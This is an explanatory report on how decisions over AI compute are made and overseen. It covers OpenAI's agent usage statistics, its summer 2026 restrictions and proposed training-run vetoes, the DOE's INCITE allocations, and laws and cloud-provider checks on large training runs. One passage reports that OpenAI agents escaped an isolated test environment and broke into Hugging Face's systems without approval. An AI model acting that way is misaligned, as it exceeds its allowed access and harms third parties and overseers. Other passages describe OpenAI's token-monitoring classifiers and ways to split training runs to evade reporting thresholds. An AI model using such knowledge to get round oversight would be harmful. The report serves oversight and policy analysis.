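By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

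*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) took the figure to mean that agents produced more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that the figure measures only how long agents run, which was 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Ten agents that each spend an hour on the wrong bug would therefore still add ten agent-hours to the total.

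In October, each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). This figure includes weekends, so it is not directly comparable with the 3.1. It comes to about 8 agent-workdays per human workday if researchers work 40 hours a week, or about 5.3 if they work 60. Agent time grew quickly relative to human time under either assumption.

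Other agents start some of these agents. Suppose a researcher starts one agent, which hands parts of its task to five subagents, and all six run for half an hour. The researcher has initiated one workload and the agent has initiated five, for a total of three agent-hours. OpenAI includes subagents in its count of the agents each researcher has running at once, and Jungco writes that the 3.1 figure includes them too. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once and over 10% were running at least 16, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The September post does not separate the agents that people started from those that agents started, so readers cannot use it to calculate the share of workloads that people initiate.

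Some researchers use agents far more than others. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent inference a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, the figure rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. Among 100 researchers, the ten heaviest users would together use at least $230,000 a day, and the fifty lightest at most $120,000. Part of the gap reflects different jobs, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects.

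The median researcher's spending began rising steeply in late July. Willison (2026) guesses that employees gained access then to the model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the decision to give employees access to a new model increased agents' use of compute more than months of gradual adoption had.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but also that its compute had grown a lot. More compute may let researchers run more experiments even without help from agents.

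### What agents can do without help

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. On tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to give agents only suitable work, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

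The rates differ widely by type of work:

| Type of work | Tasks that agents completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

Of these, launching a training run is the closest to starting work. The 35% is a success rate, so it is weak evidence of what share of all training runs agents launch. If researchers start 80 of 100 runs themselves and ask agents to start the other 20, agents that succeed 35% of the time will launch seven of the 100 without help.

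In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is good evidence that researchers were paying attention, but intervening in a task is different from approving its use of chips. A researcher might only correct a file name halfway through, when the agent may already have used many chips. People also help after the agent has finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

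### A decision can be very short

OpenAI sorted its agents' work with a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list takes its name from O\*NET, a database that economists use to study which parts of American jobs machines can do. O\*NET describes about 1,000 occupations, but its tasks are too broad to track the automation of AI research. Epoch therefore broke the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks, which it grouped into six phases:

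| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and testing models, and keeping hardware and services working |
| Analyze | Results of experiments, models' behavior and outside research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

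The first phase, which includes decisions such as whether to continue a project with mixed results, matters most for control of compute. OpenAI measured how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, its agents produced for each kind of work. In January, most tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work, and technical help and monitoring had grown notably. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of their output.

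OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. The small share of tokens spent on planning is weak evidence for this, because token counts are a poor measure of how much a decision matters. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens of code for a test that uses eight GPUs for an hour. It then writes a 20-token message recommending that the team train a larger version on 10,000 GPUs for two weeks, and a manager agrees without looking further. The recommendation accounts for 0.01% of the tokens but leads to 3.36 million GPU-hours, compared with eight for the test.

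A low share of planning tokens is still some evidence for OpenAI's view. An agent that chose between projects would probably have to compare many results first, which would take a lot of text. But a classifier could easily put the comparison under "Analyze" and only the final sentence under "Decide". A better test would record which decisions agents recommended, how often people followed the recommendations, and how much compute each decision redirected.

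Researchers' own accounts are more direct evidence. Infobae reports that OpenAI asked them where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

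These accounts fit OpenAI's claim that people still lead, though researchers may remember their own contributions better than a program's. The accounts are also about ideas, and having an idea is different from deciding how many chips to use on it. One researcher told OpenAI he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in choosing ideas for long.

Epoch also rated how far current AI had automated each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, called "Leads", it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch acknowledges its ratings are subjective.

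In a September 2026 index of its own research, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, so the category resembles Epoch's level 4. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models tend to overstate Claude's role, the 26% is too high, although the increase since February may still be real.

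Neither scale shows who decided to use the compute. Claude could lead every task in a project that a person chose and funded. At level 4, a person approves the results, but only after the experiment has used the chips.

### Where the chips went in August

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had approved this. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident. There are outside reports on the incident, but all the figures on agents and research at OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies themselves.

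OpenAI responded on 20 July by shutting down its container service, which runs programs in separate compartments so that they cannot interfere with the rest of a machine. Much of its reinforcement learning (RL) depended on this service because many of the tasks models practise on involve running code. OpenAI later restored the service with much tighter rules. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

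The July restrictions sharply reduced the compute used for RL. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. The company then assessed each workload before letting it resume. Researchers who had been free to start work within a standing budget now needed separate approval for some of that work.

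The second set of restrictions followed on 7 August, when early tests indicated that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety rules. Astra could then run only in research environments with higher security. Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

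OpenAI gives only these percentages, but they are enough to calculate how the chips were divided. Let *A* be Astra's allocation before the change and *B* the allocation of all other models. Astra lost 0.592*A* and the others gained 0.172*B*. Since the gain was 85% of the loss,

0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*

which gives *B* ≈ 2.93*A*. Astra therefore had 1/(1 + 2.93), or about a quarter, of the total. For every 100 GPUs allocated to this work beforehand, the change looked like this:

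| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The total fell by only about 2%. If OpenAI's "about 85%" means anywhere from 80% to 90%, Astra started with 24–27% of the GPUs and the total fell by 1.4–3.2%.

OpenAI rents almost all of its chips. A new rule about which model could run where moved roughly one chip in eight to other work, but the same companies still owned the chips and OpenAI still used them. Counting chips by owner or by user would therefore not have shown the change.

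This calculation covers only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, not other training or the inference that serves customers. The starting point was also unusual. Most of the compute that Astra used between 20 July and 6 August went to tests of new safety and security measures, so some of the fall may reflect the end of those tests. Other teams may have been recovering from the July shutdown at the same time, which would have raised their GPU use even without the new rule.

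OpenAI nevertheless thinks researchers probably moved chips from Astra to other models. It bases this partly on colleagues' accounts of finding new uses for compute that the rules had made unavailable to Astra. The explanation is plausible, since idle AI chips are expensive and researchers usually have more experiments in mind than they can run. It also suggests that whoever imposed the restrictions decided what could not run, and many researchers then decided what to run instead. OpenAI does not say how much of the replacement work agents started.

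The July restrictions reduced total compute for RL because they affected a service that many kinds of RL shared. Researchers could not get around them by switching to another model, which they were able to do in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restricting one model may move compute to other research instead of slowing AI development overall.

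That conclusion is reasonable for the amount of compute, but less so for progress. GPUs used to improve an older model may add less to the company's best capabilities than they would have if used on Astra. OpenAI said that meeting the higher standards had required a lot of engineering work and significantly delayed frontier research. In mid-August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

### Who can refuse a training run

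The summer's restrictions were mostly a response to an emergency. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed a permanent procedure. Before any frontier RL run continues, the people responsible would have to document why it is safe. Ideally this document would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because models can develop new abilities in ways that are hard to predict.

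According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the document would be reviewed by senior people, each of whom could veto the run, including the head or vice president of research responsible for it, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. OpenAI had begun to adopt these measures and expected to revise them.

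The three reviewers approve a particular workload, not a standing budget. Any one of them can stop a run, but all three must agree to start one. If each independently refused a random 10% of proposals, only about 73% would pass. Real reviewers are unlikely to disagree that often, because they work for the same company and see the same evidence, and one of them, the research head, may have proposed the run. Vetoes also do little if the reviewers sign without reading.

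Under the proposal, an RL run that uses thousands of GPUs would need the consent of perhaps three or four executives, while hundreds of researchers and their agents could keep starting smaller experiments within standing budgets. Agents would start many workloads, but weighting them by compute would give much more importance to the few runs that executives had approved.

A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees the process. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This shows that people at OpenAI sometimes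 refuse to advance a model. To judge how much the reviews matter, outsiders would also need to know how many proposals the reviewers rejected or changed.

Software also plays a growing part in stopping work. Since the summer, automatic classifiers have inspected every token monitored models produce. They pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and their purpose. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

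Under the September proposal, a training run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. So an AI system could halt a large run overnight without a person making that decision. OpenAI's employees would still have set the rule and could restart the run in the morning.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI made its best-known public commitment on allocating compute in July 2023, when it announced a team for "superalignment", meaning research on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

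In May 2024, *Fortune* reported that the team had never come close to receiving that amount. Anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, which supports part of *Fortune*'s report.

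The promise applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it was smaller than it sounds. If "secured" meant roughly the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2023, 20% would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what the company had two years later. The amount could have been much larger if OpenAI was also counting chips it had ordered but not received. Without an agreed total and a record of what the team received, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

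OpenAI's more recent figures don't show how much compute safety research gets either. The November post reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. But this measures weeks of people's work, including work by new employees and by researchers who moved from other areas, and a team can double in size without getting more GPUs.

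### The cost of doing without agents

People at OpenAI can still switch its agents off, but how willing they would be to do so depends on what they would lose. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer working with a model from 2024.

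These questions were hypothetical, but the answers are consistent with other changes in how people work. In 2026, attendance fell at sessions that several teams held to help researchers with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. If the agents disappeared, the experts could answer questions again, but by then they might know less about the systems the agents had been repairing.

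OpenAI is starting to resemble Hart's mine owner, but the resemblance is still limited. In July it stopped a large part of its most advanced research and accepted the delay, as the reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* would predict of people who have delegated work without losing control. Exame reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the faster progress of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation.

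Competition could make such pauses harder. Pachocki said in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. In November he proposed that AI developers agree not to go beyond a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. He evidently doubts that one company can hold back for long while others continue. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry. Pachocki also expects that AI may help find improvements to pre-training as early as 2027. A pause would then slow OpenAI more than the one in July did, because the company would lose AI's help with research ideas as well as with programming.

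## Public supercomputers, where requests and approvals are recorded

OpenAI never published how much compute its superalignment team asked for or received, so outsiders could not check whether it kept its promise of 20%. The US Department of Energy publishes much of this information for its largest scientific supercomputers. Its main programme for sharing them out, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), awards computing time to researchers from any country. Anyone can look up who leads a project, where that person works and how many hours the project received.

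INCITE covers two very large machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In 2026 it also covered Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. Researchers use the machines mainly to simulate things like fusion plasmas, exploding stars and proteins, but some projects train AI models. Frontier is made up of 9,856 computers, called nodes, with four GPUs each. Its total of 39,424 GPUs is less than a fifth of the number in Colossus 1.

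### From a proposal to a quarterly report

According to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026), a team applies with a project description of up to 15 pages. The team must show that the research matters and that no smaller machine could do the work. It divides its request into milestones and states how many node-hours each one needs. A node-hour is the use of one node for one hour, so ten runs that each occupy 5,000 nodes for 12 hours need 600,000 node-hours.

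In each scientific field, a panel of outside experts judges the research, the team and whether the requested hours are reasonable. Meanwhile, staff at the two laboratories check whether the team's software is ready and uses the machine efficiently. Applicants can get a small amount of computing time in advance to test this.

A committee of the facilities' directors and other senior managers then chooses the projects, based mainly on the panels' rankings, and the Department of Energy must approve them. If teams request more time than the machines can supply, the committee may give a project fewer hours than its team requested, using the project's milestones to decide what to cut. Rejected applicants can appeal if they think the committee made a procedural or clerical error, but not because they disagree with its judgment of the science.

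Once its institutions have signed a user agreement, the team can draw on its INCITE award as a standing budget by submitting jobs, which a scheduler places on the machine. The project's leader reports on milestones and publications every quarter, and INCITE reviews two- and three-year awards every year.

### Twice as many hours requested as granted

The 2027 call closed in the summer of 2026, and INCITE planned to announce the awards that November. In the 2026 round, the committee accepted 75 of 142 proposals, according to Berrill and colleagues. The official announcement, INCITE (2025), gives the number of proposals as 143.

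| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours granted | Share granted | Projects | Median award (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 45% | 50 | 700,000 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 55% | 37 | 780,000 |
| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 36% | 15 | 150,000 |

Some projects received time on more than one machine, so the second-to-last column adds up to more than 75. Teams asked for about 142 million node-hours and received about 69 million, or 48%. These totals are rough because a node-hour on Aurora provides a different amount of computing from one on Frontier.

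Competition for the machines has grown. In the 2024 round, teams submitted 108 proposals and asked for 103.5 million node-hours, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. Two years later, teams asked for over a third more node-hours, and INCITE again accepted 75 projects.

INCITE sets aside 10% of its time for researchers who earned their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. In the 2026 round, 13 of 37 such applicants succeeded and received 16% of the hours. Berrill and colleagues write that the panels judged these applicants on merit alone, so the reserved share may have made little difference that year.

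### Who allocates the other 40%

INCITE allocates up to 60% of each machine's "allocatable" time, which presumably excludes maintenance, breakdowns and gaps between jobs. If 37 million node-hours were 60% of Frontier's allocatable time, the total was about 62 million. Running every node all year would give 86 million.

Another programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), gets about 30% in the usual split, though insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) gives a range of 10% to 30% of each machine. ALCC belongs to the department's office for advanced computing research and favours work related to the department's goals.

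The directors of the two facilities allocate the remaining 10%. They accept requests all year and typically grant up to a few thousand node-hours, often to teams preparing an INCITE proposal. They can also use this time for their facility's own strategic programmes. On Frontier, 10% would be about 6 million node-hours a year, equivalent to seven average INCITE awards.

### What outsiders can work out from the lists

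INCITE (2026) has a fact sheet for each project that lists the leader, other senior researchers, their institutions and the hours granted on each machine, and summarizes the research. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) publishes a yearly list of projects on its machines. Adding up the INCITE entries in ALCF's *2025 Award List* gives about 20.9 million node-hours. The ten largest of the 46 entries account for 53% of those hours, and projects led by companies such as JPMorgan Chase and GE Aerospace account for about 3%.

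Eight of the projects, led by Argonne's own scientists, received 4.1 million node-hours, or about 20%. Outsiders can therefore check how much computing time Argonne's employees receive, but they can only guess at this for Google DeepMind. The 20% is approximate because the list combines hours on Aurora and Polaris and doesn't show how each team divides its time among its members' institutions.

One of these eight projects is AuroraGPT, which develops AI models for science with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Its award at Argonne rose from 920,000 node-hours in 2025 to almost 3.1 million in 2026. Its time on Aurora alone was about a tenth of all the time INCITE granted on that machine. Both senior researchers listed on its fact sheet work at Argonne. Outside panels reviewed the proposals, and Argonne's staff may know the machine best, so this isn't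 evidence of favouritism. But because the figures are public, a rival team can ask why AuroraGPT received so much.

Argonne's list also groups projects by the programme that approved them. It has the least information about the directors' share, the computing time that the fewest people control. It gives hours for INCITE and ALCC projects, but gives none for directors' share projects and includes only "a sampling" of them.

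The comparison of requested and granted hours is less detailed. Berrill and colleagues give totals for each machine, while the fact sheets give only what each successful team received. If two teams each asked for a million node-hours and the committee had a million to give, the totals would be the same whether it gave one team everything or each team half.

### What happens inside an award

The median award on Frontier, 700,000 node-hours, could cover ten runs that each use 7,000 nodes for ten hours, or 70,000 runs that each use ten nodes for an hour. A researcher might start each of the ten large runs personally, but a program would almost certainly start the 70,000 small ones. The fact sheets for both projects would list the same number of hours.

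INCITE expects some teams to automate their work. Berrill and colleagues advise that a project with many loosely connected simulations may qualify if it has software to manage them. Reviewers can judge such a project's plan, but they approve it months before the software starts most of the runs.

AI can also make decisions within an award. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received a million node-hours on Frontier to simulate how water and heat flow through cracks in hot underground rock. An AI system will adjust the model to local conditions in the rock. Outsiders know this because the team included it in its project summary, which does not give the share of the computing that will depend on the AI's choices. Another team could adopt a similar method midyear without any change to its award.

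The facilities themselves have much more information. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) has an internal system that tracks each project's allocation, and project members can see how much they have used. In 2024, OLCF added daily totals for programmes with very large numbers of small jobs. Even these records might not distinguish a job that a person submitted from one that an agent submitted through the person's account.

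Outsiders also can't tell how carefully the reviewers read the proposals, even if the workload was manageable. INCITE used 109 reviewers for the 2026 round. If three people read each proposal, each reviewer had about four to read.

The acceptance rates also don't show how well the reviewers chose. The committee accepted 46% of new proposals, but a lottery could have produced the same rate. The reviewers judged 88% of all proposals to have merit, and around 50 of those received nothing, so the hard part of the job was choosing among good proposals. INCITE accepted 19 of 20 renewals, but this doesn't necessarily make renewal a formality. The programme's manager has to approve a team before it can apply for renewal, so the weakest projects may never have reached the reviewers.

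### An AI programme with less detail

In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the mission's first year. Universities lead 168 of the first 278, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026). The same article says the department gave only a combined sum for the 12 larger awards it made in October. INCITE, by contrast, publishes the hours for each project.

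Part of the computing for the Genesis Mission comes from Lux, an AI supercomputer that Oak Ridge built with the chip maker AMD and opened to scientists in November 2026. About half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year will go to the Genesis Mission and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Although Lux is at a public laboratory, public records may cover only half of its work, depending on what AMD publishes.

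### Could commercial data centers keep such records?

Companies already accept some openness in return for time on public machines. Oak Ridge has hosted 175 industrial projects in five years, according to Shankar (2025). INCITE allows companies to keep their results secret if they pay the full cost of the computing. These companies still go through the same peer review and must leave confidential information out of their proposals.

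An AI developer would have more to lose from disclosure. GE Aerospace reveals little about a future engine by disclosing that it is simulating airflow. But if OpenAI announced in January that it had allocated 100,000 GPUs to a training run until April, its competitors could guess when its next model would arrive and roughly how large it would be. Finding outside reviewers would also be a problem, because many of the people best able to judge such a run work for competitors.

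Publishing the figures a year late, or only for broad categories of work, would remove much of this risk. Google could disclose how its running chips were divided among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products without describing any experiments.

INCITE's approval process is far too slow for a company that trains frontier models. New proposals for 2027 were due on 15 June 2026, seven and a half months before the awards begin on 1 February 2027. In August 2026, OpenAI moved about one in eight of the GPUs it used for reinforcement learning research to other models within about a week. But most of INCITE's delay comes from collecting and comparing proposals once a year. A company could let an executive decide in an afternoon and still record what each team asked for, what it received and who approved it.

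Inference fits this kind of record least well. A chatbot receives millions of requests, too many to list individually in a useful way, so a company would have to record the capacity for the whole product as one standing budget. That would show how much compute executives had approved for the chatbot, but not who was using it. The company could examine a random sample of requests to estimate the share that came from agents. A sample of 10,000 would usually give an estimate within one percentage point of the true share, provided the company could tell which requests came from agents.

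Public and private owners also have different reasons to keep records. The Department of Energy gives out public property, and Berrill and colleagues cite a 2004 law as the basis for awarding computing time by competition and merit. A company decides how to divide its chips, and may not want its customers or researchers to know who was refused. If it voluntarily published figures on requests and approvals, it could stop as soon as they became embarrassing.

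## Laws that require records of large training runs and cloud customers

Several laws now require developers of the largest AI models to report to a government or to the public. American export rules, which aim to keep advanced chips out of China's reach, also require some chip sellers to find out who will rent the chips.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Most laws on large models apply only if training took more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. To estimate the total, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve.

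An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training. Suppose a developer runs 38,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 34% utilisation:

38,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁵

This is just below 10²⁶, the threshold in the main American laws, and another thousand chips would take the run over it. The European threshold is 10²⁵, so a tenth as many chips would be enough. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for the same time at the same utilisation. That seems too high, because by this formula 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

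Someone who knows only how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have run, but not the actual number. The developer can calculate the actual number because it also knows the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' capacity it used. It can also estimate the number from the model's parameter count and the amount of training text, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token.

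At 34% utilisation, a cluster the size of Colossus 1 would pass 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Anthropic would have to report as the developer if it trained a model there, even though SpaceX owns the chips.

### What the laws require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | What they report, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for these models since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | That the model meets the threshold, within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will |
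| US executive order of October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and holders of very large clusters | Planned and current training, security and test results, on a continuing basis; the location and size of clusters |
| US proposal of January 2024 on cloud customers | Apparently never adopted | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | How they identify foreign customers, every year; large training runs by those customers, within 15 days |
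| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Safety plans and model reports, published; serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely the same developers as in California | Similar plans and reports; serious incidents, within 72 hours |

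The European rule can reveal a large run earliest. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. According to the Act's preamble, training takes a lot of planning, including reserving compute, so a developer can know before the run ends that it will pass the threshold. A notice to the European Commission therefore suggests that someone at the company has committed the chips, but the Act doesn't require the company to name that person.

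The American executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, would have shown more about how owners and users are connected. It required developers to report training runs above a threshold, and anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report its location. Had it still been in force when SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceX would probably have had to report the cluster, and Anthropic would probably have had to report any training run above the threshold that it planned there.

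California's law applies once a developer has started training a model above the threshold, but it does not require the developer to report that training has started. The largest developers must publish a plan that includes how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they have found from internal use. A company could meet these duties without recording who decided to begin the training run.

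None of the five rules requires a named person to approve a training run. OpenAI proposed a veto for senior executives in September 2026, but this is a company policy that OpenAI is free to change.

The thresholds also apply to each model separately. If agents ran 100,000 experiments of 10²¹ operations each, they would use 10²⁶ operations in total, but no single experiment would come near a threshold. Most of the work that OpenAI's agents start probably consists of small experiments like these. Inference doesn't count towards the thresholds unless it is part of training, however many chips it uses.

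One American bill may come closer to addressing whether people or AI systems make the decisions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. An auditor would presumably have to establish which steps people took and which they left to AI.

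### What a cloud provider can tell a regulator

All the duties on developers depend on companies reporting honestly, even though they have reasons to reveal little. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Providers would keep records of large customers, check what those customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. They would also help protect models from theft.

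Providers already have much of the information they would need:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details, internet addresses and devices | Yes | Who is renting, unless the details are false |
| Number and type of chips, and hours rented | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Electricity use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training or inference |
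| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| Code, training data and settings | Normally no | Which model the customer is training, and on what |

Heim and colleagues expected large training runs in 2024 to show a steady load, unlike inference, as well as regular patterns of traffic between chips and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained programs to recognise workloads from this kind of data. In one experiment using records from over 3,000 AI workloads, a program told ten types of model apart with 95% accuracy. Other programs have identified different computing work about as accurately from electricity use alone.

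Those results may not carry over to commercial data centers. The researchers ran most of the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody tried to disguise them. Training has also changed since 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time answering questions and running code, which can look more like inference.

Even a program that detects frontier model training with 95% accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of a provider's 1,000 large customers are training frontier models, and the program classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the real cases and about 50 other customers. Heim and colleagues would first pick out customers with enough chips to train a frontier model. If only 50 customers had enough, including all ten real cases, there would be about two false alarms. The provider would also ask those customers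 what they were doing and investigate if the answer didn't fit the data.

The provider would still know little about who made the decision. Its records might show which account requested 40,000 chips, when, and from which device, but they would not normally show whether a researcher or an agent started each job or which executive approved the spending. The customer has that information, if anyone recorded it.

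The proposal also gives regulators an independent check only when the developer and the cloud provider are different companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud providers could contradict what those companies tell regulators. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies that use their own chips as well, but Google would then be checking its own reports on DeepMind.

### Privacy and evasion

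Cloud customers may object that their providers would be spying on them for the government. Heim and colleagues answer that providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance, and that few customers run workloads large enough to matter. They oppose giving providers routine access to customers' code and data. They acknowledge that detailed measurements from individual machines could reveal something about a customer's data, so providers would need clear rules on what they collect and how they use it.

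The reply is convincing about the number of chips and hours, which a provider must know to charge for them. It is less convincing about giving those records to a government, because a customer may accept that Amazon knows its electricity use and still not want a government to know when it is training its next model. Foreign customers may object most if the records go to Washington. They could move to providers in countries with looser rules, and Heim and colleagues accept that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

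Confidential computing might let regulators check more of what cloud customers do without seeing their code or data. A protected part of a chip can prove a particular fact, such as that a customer ran a certain safety test. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested this for large AI workloads.

A customer could avoid the rules by splitting a training run among providers. For example, a developer could rent 40,000 H100s for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, moving the half-trained model from one to the next. Each provider would count about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the American threshold of 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues suggest recording the rate of computation as well as the total, because each provider would see a customer computing fast enough to pass the threshold in 90 days. A regulator would then have to compare the three providers' reports.

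If the developer instead used ten smaller clusters at once, neither the rate nor the total at any one provider would stand out. But the clusters would have to exchange data throughout the run, which would slow the training, and providers measure the traffic that enters and leaves their data centers. The developer could also rent through shell companies. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers identify the people who ultimately own a large customer, as banks do for risky clients. These checks make evasion more expensive, but a government with plenty of money and patience could probably still do it.

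### Chips that never cross the border

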